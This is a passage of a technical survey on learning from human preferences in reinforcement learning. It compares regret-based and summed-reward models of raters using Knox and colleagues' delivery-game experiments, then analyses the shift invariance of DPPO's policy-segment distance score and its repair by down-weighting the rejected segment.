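$$\big[r_0 + \gamma V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[r_1 + \gamma V^*(s_2) - V^*(s_1)\big] = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V^*(s_2) - V^*(s_0).$$

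The value of the middle state cancels. The same happens to all intermediate states in a longer segment, which leaves

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^n V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0),$$

where $s_n$ is the state after the last action. Regret therefore takes the partial return, adds the value of the position in which the clip ends, and subtracts the value of the position in which it began. If two clips start in the same state and both finish the run, the extra terms cancel and the two models make the same prediction.

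### Both scores on a small grid

Suppose the gripper moves one cell at a time on a grid. Reaching the handle earns 1 and ends the run, every other move earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The best policy has a discounted return of $0.9^{d-1}$ from $d$ moves away, which is 1 next to the handle, 0.9 from two moves away and 0.81 from three.

| Clip of two moves | Distance from handle | Partial return | Value at start | Discounted value at end | Score by regret |
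|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Steps away and comes back | 3, 4, 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.15 |
| Retreats | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| Reaches the handle | 2, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The clips that start three moves away all have the same partial return, while regret ranks them in the order one would hope. In the last row, the clip that reaches the handle has a higher partial return than the one that only approaches it, but only because its gripper started closer. The two clips have equal regret, because neither gripper could have done better from where it started.

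With rewards this small, the regret model gives the approaching clip only a 57% chance of being preferred to the retreating one. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises this to 94%. In Knox and colleagues' grid example, every step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. Two clips of two steps each have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 0 and the other a regret of 4, so the model gives the clip with zero regret a 98% chance of being preferred.

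### Potential shaping drops out

Potential shaping with a potential $\Phi$ changes the return from any state $s$ onwards by $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does. Both optimal quantities therefore fall by the same amount:

$$V'^*(s) = V^*(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping doesn't change the optimal advantage, which is the difference between the optimal action value and the optimal state value, so it doesn't change any segment's regret. In the earlier drawer example, a potential of 3 at the handle lowered the chance of preferring the pulling clip from 0.88 to 0.27 under summed rewards. Under the regret model, the prediction is the same before and after shaping. Comparisons made by regret therefore can't distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions. This is harmless for choosing a policy, since they all have the same best policies.

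### What regret comparisons determine

Knox and colleagues prove that regret comparisons determine the set of best policies. The proof assumes unlimited labels for every pair of segments of some fixed length, from a rater who judges by regret. A segment's regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the segment's actions are best actions. The top-ranked segments therefore contain every best action in every state, and no other actions. A reward function that fits the labels perfectly must produce the same ranking, so it has the same top-ranked segments and therefore the same best policies.

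The argument depends only on the ranking, so it holds even if the rater never makes a mistake. Summed rewards have no comparable lower bound, and the clips with the highest partial return may contain poor decisions.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which action is a mistake. In the earlier drawer task, each step spent holding the handle has a reward of −1, so wasting such a step has a regret of 1. If we add 3 to every reward, each of these steps has a reward of 2, and opening the drawer becomes the mistake instead. Comparisons by regret therefore reveal the constant even if all segments are equally long.

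Partial return can also fail when outcomes are random. When the arm could either pull steadily or yank, an errorless rater who summed rewards gave the same labels whether or not yanking was the best action. The regret of a yank doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. Under the first reward function, a yank has a regret of 0 and a steady pull has a regret of 0.5. Under the second, a yank has a regret of 0.25 and a steady pull has a regret of 0. Labels based on regret therefore differ between the two reward functions and identify the better action in each case. In Knox and colleagues' version, a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble has even odds of losing 10 or winning some amount, so the best action depends on whether the prize is above or below 10.

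Partial return can also fail without any randomness. Suppose the arm can end the run at once for a reward of −4, or take a detour of two steps that each earn −1. The detour is better because its total is −2. If each of its steps earned −3 instead, the total would be −6 and ending at once would be better. An errorless rater who compares one-step clips by their rewards prefers a detour step to the immediate ending in both cases. A rater who judges by regret prefers the detour step only in the first case, because regret includes what happens after the clip.

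If a rater scores segments by summed reward, comparisons of one-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and another gives a reward of 2 one step later. The first is better if $\gamma$ is below one half and the second if it is above, but the immediate rewards are 1 and 0 for any $\gamma$. The immediate regrets depend on $\gamma$, so regret comparisons contain information about it.

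All these results concern labels that a model generates for itself. They show that people's labels would be more informative if people judged by regret, but they don't show whether people do.

### How people compared delivery routes

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. A van gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run. It loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Some cells also contain a coin that adds 1 point or a roadblock that subtracts 1. The researchers made bad moves easy to spot but the best route hard to find from most cells, so that participants would sometimes violate the regret model's assumption that they can recognise optimal behaviour.

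Participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, learned the rewards as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor answers to a comprehension survey and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't, leaving 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The researchers had deliberately included many pairs for which the two models predict different preferences, so the difference between the models is probably larger here than on randomly chosen pairs.

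They computed each model's predictions from the true rewards, fitting only a scale factor, and tested them on held-out answers.

| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 |

Regret predicts the answers better than partial return, but neither predicts them very well. A loss of 0.573 is equivalent to giving every chosen clip a probability of about 56%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because any model's loss on a tie is at least 0.69. Allowing for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming that 10% of answers were random, made no difference to the fit.

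The fitted weights differ from the regret model's mainly on the value of the start state. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the value of the end state has a weight of 0.94 and the value of the start state has a weight of −0.53. The regret model would require 1 and −1, and the partial-return model 0 and 0. People evidently cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the rewards along the way. They corrected for its starting position only about half as much as regret implies, so they would probably give some extra credit to the gripper that started close to the handle.

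### Learning rewards from the same answers

Fitting a reward function by regret is harder than fitting one by summed rewards, because the optimal values depend on the reward function and change whenever training adjusts it. Recomputing them would mean solving a reinforcement learning problem at every step. Knox and colleagues avoided this with *successor features*, which are the expected amounts of each rewarded feature, such as coins or brick cells, that a policy will collect from a given state. Multiplying these amounts by the current reward weights gives the policy's value directly. The algorithm did this for 70 policies and used roughly the highest result to approximate the optimal value. Training was slower than with summed rewards, and the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so the researchers kept the reward function with the lowest loss.

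They measured the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is the best possible return, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often than the other model.

For this comparison, the researchers had collected extra pairs in which one clip ended early. These pairs help the partial-return model because they provide evidence about the constant added to each step. Without them, the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random movement, while the regret model scored 0.999. Much of regret's practical benefit in this task therefore comes from solving the problem of the constant.

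The researchers also generated 100 random delivery grids and trained each model on simulated preferences that followed its own assumptions. With 30 preferences, the regret model found a near-optimal policy in 83 grids and the partial-return model in 73. With 3,000 preferences, the counts were 96 and 91. Longer segments especially helped the partial-return model, and the two models performed about equally well with error-free preferences and 20-step segments. When the researchers instead trained each model on preferences generated by the other, the partial-return model did better.

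### When regret-based answers are fitted as rewards

That last result suggests why the summed-reward model works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines what a standard algorithm learns when its raters judge by regret. The algorithm fits a number $g(s,a)$ to each step so that differences between the segments' sums predict the raters' answers. If those answers come from regret, the numbers that fit are the optimal advantages, which the algorithm then uses as rewards.

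With exact advantages, this mistake is harmless. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so the best possible return from every state is 0, and an agent achieves it by always taking an action with advantage 0. These actions are also the best ones under the true reward. The optimal advantage is in effect the true reward after potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, so each step's reward already reflects its long-term consequences. The discount factor therefore no longer matters, and the agent needs no policy search because it can take the action with the highest learned advantage. Hejna and colleagues later built on this by writing the advantage in terms of the policy's log-probabilities.

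In practice the algorithm only estimates the advantages, and because of shift invariance the highest estimate in each state may not be 0. This doesn't affect an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate, since an added constant changes every action's estimate equally, but an agent that treats the estimates as rewards can learn a very poor policy.

In a grid where every move has a reward of −1 and there is no discount, stepping away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and stepping back has an advantage of 0, so a loop of these two moves sums to −2. If the fitted advantages are too high by more than 1 per step, the loop's sum becomes positive, and the policy that maximises the fitted sum circles forever. If every loop has a negative sum, that policy always ends the run, even in a task where continuing would be better.

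Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. In only 75 runs did treating the numbers as rewards give a different result from acting on them directly. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which approach did better, and in the other two both approaches were near-optimal. The mistake is therefore usually harmless in small grids, but a designer can't tell in advance what the sign will be.

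Subtracting the highest number in each state removes the problem if raters judge by regret. The researchers advise against it because it can change which policies are best if raters actually sum rewards. They prefer to include clips that continue past the end of a run. In their tests with regret-based answers, this moved the highest numbers closer to 0, though not all the way.

### What the regret model asks of raters

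To judge a segment by regret, a rater must know roughly what the best behaviour would have been. That is plausible for a van on a grid, but much less so for a robot with many joints or a game the rater has never played. *SP3O* (2026) objects to this assumption and proposes a model between partial return and regret. The model still counts what is likely to happen after the segment, but requires the rater to understand only how events would unfold under the policy being judged.

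*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses another score, which Marklund and Van Roy introduced in 2024. It adds the reward within the segment to the value that the rater anticipates from the end state, and doesn't correct for the starting position. Knox and colleagues had tried a similar score, with the optimal value of the end state, and found that using regret produced equally good or better learned rewards from their human data. The fitted weight of −0.53 on the starting position is about halfway between 0, as in this score, and −1, as in regret, so the delivery study doesn't clearly favour either as a description of people.

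The discount factor is another weak point. The identifiability proof allows the algorithm to infer it, but the human experiments fixed it in advance. Suppose a rater can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 three steps later. The later reward is worth 1.46 now if $\gamma = 0.9$, so waiting is better, but only 0.69 if $\gamma = 0.7$, so waiting is worse. An algorithm that assumes 0.9 will misinterpret the choices of a rater who discounts by 0.7, and may learn distorted rewards to fit them. Knox and colleagues also note that people generally don't discount by a constant factor per step.

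Under the regret model, raters ignore luck when outcomes are random. They prefer a failed yank to a successful steady pull whenever yanking had the higher expected return. Many people would presumably choose the clip in which the drawer moved. The delivery game had no randomness, so the 2022 study couldn't test whether raters ignore luck. Cho and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the optimal advantage doesn't measure a segment's true regret.

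### Changing how people judge

Whether people judge by outcomes or by decisions may depend on what they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox, Booth and Stone tried to steer raters towards a chosen preference model without changing the rewards they were judging by. The experiments again used the delivery game and compared each intervention with a control group.

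| Intervention | Intended model | People, steered / control | Did answers fit the model better? | Were learned rewards better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's statistic | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display each clip's statistic | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters in the same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Train raters in the same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
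| Train raters, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the statistics requires the true reward function, so it is only a proof of concept. Training participants is more practical. One group learned to compare each route's "score so far" (its partial return), and another learned to compare its "biggest possible final score", which amounts to comparing regret when both routes start in the same place. Participants practised on sample pairs and received feedback. The partial-return group's answers fitted its model better but produced worse reward functions, which the researchers attribute to that model's identifiability problems.

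Regret training did not carry over to a second game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. The researchers suspect fatigue. Participants trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on partial return, and rated their ability to apply the rule at 4.6 out of 7, against 6.0. Untrained participants also already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. Their answers fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained on partial return fitted the partial-return model. Participants also agreed more with the regret rule (6.6 out of 7) than with the partial-return rule (4.8).

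In the rewording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. The groups were very small, and the researchers had excluded 33 of 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention, so the result is weak evidence about raters in general.

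A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random location, which separated good decisions from lucky outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people count the value of wherever the van ended up. The answers instead moved significantly towards regret, which ignores the luck of where the tunnel led. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a question will produce the judgement its wording suggests.

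The researchers propose deliberately collecting both judgements of outcomes, which can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgements of decisions, which can show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

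## Scoring by the distance between policy and segment

The experiments described so far fitted a reward function by assuming that people judge a clip by its summed rewards or its regret. An and colleagues do not fit a reward function. They doubt that people judge a clip by averaging per-step rewards, since people may attend to one part and ignore the rest. They also show that the rewards an existing method learned for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, matched the true rewards poorly, which matters because the policy depends on the learned rewards. Predicting the raters' labels is easier because the algorithm can train on them directly.

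Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) trains two networks. The first is a *preference predictor*, which takes two whole segments and predicts which one a person would prefer, without assigning rewards to steps. An extra penalty keeps its prediction close to 50% when the two segments largely overlap, because predictions otherwise varied widely between almost identical segments. The predictor then labels pairs from the large unlabelled dataset, and the second network, the policy, learns from those labels. The labels record only the predicted winner, so a prediction of 51% has the same effect as one of 99%.

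DPPO assumes that a good policy is closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one. Its training is a form of *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to place an example near a similar one and far from dissimilar ones. In DPPO the policy takes the place of the example. An and colleagues note that in 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already optimised policies using distances between runs. The earlier method needed both runs to start in the same state and to come from the policy being trained, which makes it hard to use existing recordings.

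### The distance and the score

At each recorded state, DPPO measures how far the policy's action $\tilde a$ is from the recorded action $a$:

$$d_{sa}(\pi, s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot|s)}\big[\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert_2\big].$$

The double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance, and the expectation averages over the policy's random choices. The *policy-segment distance* is the mean over all the steps in the segment:

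$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{t=0}^{k} d_{sa}(\pi, s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose the drawer policy would move the gripper by (0.5, 0, 0) where the recorded arm moved it by (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), with the same force in the fingers. The distance at this step is 0.5. If the policy matches the next recorded action exactly, the distance over the two steps is 0.25. The calculation uses the recorded states and never runs the policy, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that the policy would reach those states by itself.

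In the notation of the first section, a segment's score is $S(\sigma) = -d(\pi,\sigma)$. Let $d_0$ be the distance to the preferred segment and $d_1$ the distance to the rejected one. An and colleagues train the policy to maximise

$$s = \log\frac{e^{-d_0}}{e^{-d_0}+e^{-d_1}} = -\log\left(1 + e^{\,d_0-d_1}\right),$$

averaged over all pairs. This is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so it is always negative, and values closer to zero are better.

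Because $s$ depends only on $d_0 - d_1$, it is shift-invariant, so adding the same constant $c$ to both distances does not change it. The policy can therefore move away from the preferred behaviour without changing $s$ if its distance from the rejected behaviour grows by the same amount. An and colleagues call this a minor drawback and repair it by multiplying $d_1$ by a factor λ below 1, which the next section examines.

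The October 2023 version of An and colleagues' paper approximates $s$ by $\max\{0, d_0 - d_1\}$. The sign is wrong. Since $\log(1+e^z)$ is close to $\max\{0,z\}$, the approximation should be $-\max\{0, d_0 - d_1\}$. With the printed sign, a policy would score better the further it moved from the preferred segment. The formula that turns the predictor's output into labels is also reversed, and as printed it would train the policy towards the segment predicted to lose. Both are presumably slips in the write-up, because the exact formula for $s$ is correct. Even with the right sign, the approximation stays at zero once the policy is closer to the preferred segment than to the other, whereas the exact score keeps improving as the gap widens.

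### Two actions in one state

An and colleagues give no worked example of the invariance. The examples and geometry below are independent calculations from their formula.

Suppose each segment is one step from the same state, and each action is a single number. The preferred action is 1 and the rejected action is 0.

| Policy's action $x$ | $d_0$ | $d_1$ | $d_0 - d_1$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
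| −5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −1.313 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.371 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.313 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 | −1 | −0.313 |

For every $x \ge 1$ the difference is $(x-1) - x = -1$. An action of 100 therefore ties with the rater's preferred action and beats an action of 0.9, which is almost the same as the preferred one.

The slope of the score also matters, because training follows it. The score rises at a rate of about 0.54 per unit of $x$ just below 1 and is flat above 1. An optimiser that overshoots 1 therefore gets no gradient from this pair to bring the action back, and updates made for other states can move it further out. Behaviour cloning on the preferred action would pull it back. The slope is also zero below 0, so a policy that starts there, beyond the rejected action, gets no gradient from this pair even though its score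 is the worst possible.

### The ray of tied actions

Real actions have several components. Let $a^+$ be the preferred action and $a^-$ the rejected one, again in the same state. By the triangle inequality, going from $x$ to $a^-$ directly is never longer than going through $a^+$:

$$\lVert x - a^-\rVert \le \lVert x - a^+\rVert + \lVert a^+ - a^-\rVert.$$

So $d_1 - d_0$ can't exceed the distance between the two recorded actions, which we can call $D$, and the best possible score is $-\log(1+e^{-D})$. The preferred action reaches it, and so does every action

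$$x = a^+ + t\,(a^+ - a^-), \qquad t \ge 0.$$

These actions form a ray that starts at the preferred action and points directly away from the rejected one. If the policy is random, the inequality holds for each action it might draw, so a policy that spreads its choices along the whole ray also gets the best score. If $D = 0$, both segments contain the same action and every policy scores −0.693.

Actions near the ray score almost as well, even very far out. Suppose $D = 1$ and an action is 100 units from the preferred one, in a direction 30 degrees off the ray. Its distance from the rejected action is about 100.87, so its score is −0.351, which is better than the −0.371 for stopping a tenth of a unit short of the preferred action.

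Further comparisons in the same state can break the tie. If the same preferred action also beat another action in a different direction, the two rays meet only at the preferred action, which is then the only best choice. But the penalty for leaving it may be tiny. With rays 20 degrees apart and $D = 1$ for both, a policy far out between them scores about −0.317 on each pair, compared with −0.313 at the preferred action. Continuous robot data almost never contain the same state twice, so comparisons in neighbouring states, for which the network tends to choose similar actions, have to break the tie instead.

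### When the segments visit different states

An and colleagues had to collect their own labels for two of their robots. They formed each pair by picking two recorded runs at random and taking a random segment of about 100 steps from each. Two such segments will have practically no states in common. If the network is flexible enough, the policy can then choose its actions in the preferred segment's states separately from those in the rejected segment's states, so the triangle inequality no longer limits the gap.

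The best choice in the preferred segment's states is to copy the recorded actions, because nothing gained elsewhere depends on leaving them. In the rejected segment's states there is no best choice, since moving further from the recorded actions always improves the score. The strength of the push is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial d_1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,d_1-d_0}},$$

and the pull towards the preferred segment has exactly the same strength.

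| $d_0$ | $d_1$ | $s$ | Strength of push and pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.313 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 2 | −0.127 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 5 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 12 | −0.0009 | 0.0009 |

The policy in the last row resembles neither segment and has the best score in the table. Returning to the preferred behaviour would improve its score by less than a thousandth, because it is already so far from the rejected segment that the comparison is nearly certain. The score here improves along a path away from the preferred behaviour, which is a more serious degeneracy than in the shared-state example, where the score was flat along such a path.

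The shrinking gradient slows the drift. If an optimiser applied plain gradient steps directly to $d_1$, the distance would grow like the logarithm of the training time, so training for a million steps instead of a thousand would only double it. This estimate is not exact for neural networks. Many common optimisers, such as Adam, rescale each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels part of the slowdown. Changing the actions in rejected states can also change them in similar states where the recorded behaviour was good.

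As with summed rewards, contradictory labels for the same pair would make training stop widening the gap at a finite value. DPPO's preference predictor always gives the same pair the same label, so the training objective always favours a wider gap.

The predictor can also label the same segment in many pairs. Suppose it ranks segment A above B and B above C, all in different states. The total score approaches its limit of zero only if the gaps between A and B and between B and C both grow without bound. The policy therefore has to move away from B, even if B was nearly as good as A, and further still from C.

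A more basic problem is that a rejected segment may contain good actions. A clumsy arm may start next to the drawer handle and a skilful one on the far side of the table. If the rater prefers the clumsy arm because it ends up holding the handle, the score attributes the whole preference to the actions, and DPPO moves the policy towards clumsy actions at the handle and away from a skilful approach. A summed-reward model could explain the same preference by giving a higher reward to states near the handle, and the regret model would subtract the value of the starting position, but the distance score can do neither.

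Some newer methods change how a policy learns from bad examples. *PAWS* (2026) weights each recorded segment using learned advantages, limits how far the weighted distribution can move from the data, and fits the policy to the result. A poor segment then has little influence on the fit, but it doesn't push the policy away. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) keeps the push away from poor segments and adjusts it according to how far the recorded example is from the current policy. In the DPPO score, the push also weakens with distance, but so does the pull towards the preferred segment.

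### What limits on actions prevent

Most simulated robots accept commands only within a fixed range, typically from −1 to 1 for each component. Two actions with $n$ components can then be at most $2\sqrt n$ apart. An and colleagues' tasks have between 3 and 24 action components, so the maximum distance ranges from about 3.5 to 9.8. A policy therefore cannot choose an action 100 units away from the segment's action, and the score has a best attainable value even when the segments visit different states.

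The action limits shorten the ray but do not remove the tie. If the preferred action is 0.2 and the rejected one is 0, every action from 0.2 to 1 scores −0.598, so the robot could push five times as hard as in the rater's preferred clip and get the same score. The limits leave a single best action only when the preferred action is at the edge of the range and the ray points outwards.

When the segments have different states, the policy's action drifts away from the rejected one until it reaches a limit. Suppose the rejected action is 0.2. A policy that starts slightly above it moves up to 1, and one that starts slightly below it moves down to −1. Ending at −1 scores better because it is further from 0.2, but gradient steps from above won't reach it. Either way, the arm ends up using full force in states where the data may contain only gentle movements, so the action is out of distribution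 even though the robot can carry it out.

If the network's output is unrestricted and the simulator clips it to the allowed range before moving the robot, the distance can keep growing after the robot's behaviour has stopped changing. Restricting the output within the network avoids this, though the output can still settle at the edge of the allowed range.

### Other distances and other averages

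An and colleagues use the straight-line distance at each step for simplicity, though they say other distances are possible. Any distance in the mathematical sense satisfies the triangle inequality, so with a shared state the preferred action is always among the best. The choice of distance determines which other actions score equally well.

Suppose the preferred action is (1, 0) and the rejected action is (0, 0), and consider the action (1, 50). Under straight-line distance, it is almost equally far from both and scores −0.688, close to the score for a coin toss. Under the sum of absolute differences, the distances are 50 and 51, so it scores the same as the preferred action. Any component on which the two recorded actions agree has no effect on the score under this distance. For a robot hand whose actions have 24 components, that could leave much of the hand's behaviour undetermined.

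A capped distance has the opposite effect. If any distance above 1 counts as 1, then in the original example with actions 1 and 0, an action of 100 is at distance 1 from both and scores only −0.693. The preferred action is the only best choice, and in the different-states case the push stops at a distance of 1. But a policy more than 1 unit from the preferred action is not pulled towards it. The section on Contrastive Preference Learning covers squared distances, which behave differently again.

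Another option is to keep the distance and change the loss. *Beyond Reward* (2023), which appeared at about the same time as DPPO, has a network summarise each run as a list of numbers and compares it with the summary of a hypothetical optimal run. The method assumes that people prefer whichever run is more similar to the optimal one. It uses a *triplet loss*, which in its standard form is

$$\max\{0,\; d_0 - d_1 + m\},$$

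where $m$ is a margin that the designer chooses. Yang and colleagues set it to 1 when they compared this loss with their own. Once the rejected example is further away than the preferred one by the margin, the loss is zero and the push stops, so the endless improvement disappears. The loss still depends only on $d_0 - d_1$, however, so it has the same shift invariance. With a margin of 1, every action from 1 upwards in the original example has zero loss.

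The distance can also be measured without comparing actions directly. A diffusion policy generates an action by removing noise in stages, and *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) scores a segment by the policy's error in predicting noise added to the recorded actions.

DPPO averages the distances over a segment's steps, which keeps the score comparable between short and long segments. However, the policy must move much further from the rejected actions before the push fades than it would if the distances were summed. Suppose a rejected segment has 100 steps and the policy has moved 0.1 away from each recorded action, while matching the preferred segment exactly. The mean gap is 0.1, and the push still has 95% of its initial strength. With summed distances, the gap would be 10 and the push would be almost zero. Taking the mean here has the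 same effect on the predicted preference as dividing the summed distances by a temperature of 100. With three action components between −1 and 1, the push under averaging never falls below about 6% of its initial strength.

The mean also lets large deviations at a few steps substitute for small deviations at every step. If actions are unbounded, a policy could copy 99 of the rejected segment's 100 steps and still score well, because moving 100 units away at the remaining step raises the mean distance by 1. Limits on the actions largely prevent this, because a single step in the three-component example can add at most 0.035 to the mean.

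Equal weighting remains a problem even with limits. If an arm grips the drawer handle correctly for 90 steps and slips during the last 10, a rater may reject the clip because of the slip. Nine tenths of the push away from the clip then falls on steps where the grip was correct. An and colleagues objected to reward models partly because people may attend to only part of a segment, but their own distance also gives every step the same weight.

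## What down-weighting the rejected segment penalises

An and colleagues repair the shift invariance of their distance score by multiplying $d_1$, the distance to the rejected segment, by a down-weighting factor λ between 0 and 1. The score for a pair becomes

$$s_\lambda = \log\frac{e^{-d_0}}{e^{-d_0}+e^{-\lambda d_1}} = -\log\left(1+e^{\,d_0-\lambda d_1}\right).$$

If both distances grow by $c$, the exponent rises by $c - \lambda c = (1-\lambda)c$, so the score falls. The paper's analysis ends with this observation. The derivations and worked numbers below are independent calculations from its formula.

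### The pull and the push

Training follows the slopes of the score, which are

$$\frac{\partial s_\lambda}{\partial d_0} = -p, \qquad \frac{\partial s_\lambda}{\partial d_1} = \lambda p, \qquad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda d_1 - d_0}}.$$

Training pulls the policy towards the preferred segment with strength $p$ and pushes it away from the rejected one with strength $\lambda p$. The original score has $\lambda = 1$, so the two effects cancel when the policy drifts away from both segments at the same rate. With $\lambda = 0.5$, half of the pull remains and draws the policy back towards the segments.

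Setting λ to 1 restores the original score and its invariance. Setting it to 0 removes the rejected segment and leaves $-\log(1+e^{d_0})$, which rewards only imitating preferred segments.

At intermediate values of λ, a policy that moves one unit further from the preferred segment keeps its score only if it also moves $1/\lambda$ units further from the rejected one, which is two units at λ = 0.5 and ten at λ = 0.1. An and colleagues used 0.5 for simulated walking robots and 0.1 for a robotic hand and a robotic arm in a kitchen.

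### One best action in a shared state

In the earlier one-state example, the preferred action is 1 and the rejected action is 0. Down-weighting breaks the tie among all actions greater than or equal to 1.

| Policy's action $x$ | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1.313 | −3.530 | −5.504 |
| 0 | −1.313 | −1.313 | −1.313 |
| 0.9 | −0.371 | −0.533 | −0.698 |
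| 1 | −0.313 | −0.474 | −0.644 |
| 3 | −0.313 | −0.974 | −1.868 |
| 100 | −0.313 | −49.0 | −89.0 |

Down-weighting also gives the score a slope in the two regions where it was originally flat. At λ = 0.5, the slope above 1 is about −0.19, which is only a third as steep as the slope on the other side of 1 but pushes an optimiser that overshoots back towards 1. Below 0, the score now rises towards the preferred action.

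The same holds for actions with any number of components. Let $D$ be the distance between the two recorded actions. The triangle inequality gives $d_1 \le d_0 + D$, and therefore

$$d_0 - \lambda d_1 \;\ge\; d_0 - \lambda(d_0 + D) \;=\; (1-\lambda)\,d_0 - \lambda D \;\ge\; -\lambda D.$$

A lower exponent means a better score, so no policy can score above $-\log(1+e^{-\lambda D})$. A policy that always takes the preferred action reaches this score, because it has $d_0 = 0$ and $d_1 = D$. For λ below 1, the last inequality is strict unless $d_0 = 0$, so any policy that sometimes takes a different action scores worse. The proof holds for random policies and for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

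Down-weighting the rejected segment doesn't guarantee a large penalty, however. At λ = 0.99, the preferred action is still the only optimum, but the loss is just 0.005 higher for an action of 3 than for an action of 1.

Down-weighting also rewards the policy for copying an action that appears in both segments. In the original score such a pair gives no signal, but with λ below 1 the score is $-\log(1+e^{(1-\lambda)d_0})$, which is highest when the policy copies the shared action. The policy therefore learns to grip the drawer handle properly if the arm does so in both clips, but it also learns to scrape the table on the way in if both clips show that, although no rater approved of it. Using this regulariser amounts to assuming that recorded behaviour is worth copying unless a comparison counts against it.

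### States that only the rejected segment visits

Two segments from different runs share almost no states, so the triangle inequality no longer limits the gap between the distances. In a state that only the rejected segment visits, the push $\lambda p$ is positive for every $\lambda > 0$, and the score keeps rising as the policy moves away from the recorded action.

Down-weighting the rejected segment penalises adding the same amount to both distances, but it can still reward multiplying both by the same factor. At λ = 0.5, a policy at distances 1 and 3 from the preferred and rejected segments scores −0.474. A policy at distances 2 and 6 scores higher, at −0.313, even though it is twice as far from the preferred segment.

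The next table gives the strength of the push for a policy that copies the preferred segment exactly. The last two distances are the approximate limits for robots with 3 and 24 action components.

| Distance from rejected segment | Push at λ = 1 | Push at λ = 0.5 | Push at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| 3.5 | 0.029 | 0.074 | 0.041 |
| 9.8 | 0.00006 | 0.0037 | 0.027 |

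A smaller λ makes the push weaker at first but also makes it fade more slowly, because $\lambda d_1$ grows more slowly than $d_1$. At a distance of 3.5, the push at λ = 0.5 is two and a half times as strong as without down-weighting. If nothing else acts on the policy in these states, the arm ends up at the edge of its range, as it did before the repair.

The repair has a stronger effect on the preferred segment. A policy that copies both segments exactly scores −0.693. To score higher, a policy needs $d_0 < \lambda d_1$. If no distance can exceed 3.5, any policy that scores higher is within 1.75 of the preferred segment at λ = 0.5 and within 0.35 at λ = 0.1. The original score gives no such guarantee because its bound is 3.5, the maximum distance.

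*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that offline preference methods in general can't evaluate out-of-distribution actions, because they learn from paired runs. This problem arises in the rejected segment's states, where the comparison is evidence against the recorded action but not about the action the policy takes instead. Down-weighting reduces the reward for leaving the data but doesn't supply that evidence. The policy usually stays near sensible actions because of preferred segments in neighbouring states, which the network treats similarly.

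### Relabelling the unlabelled recordings

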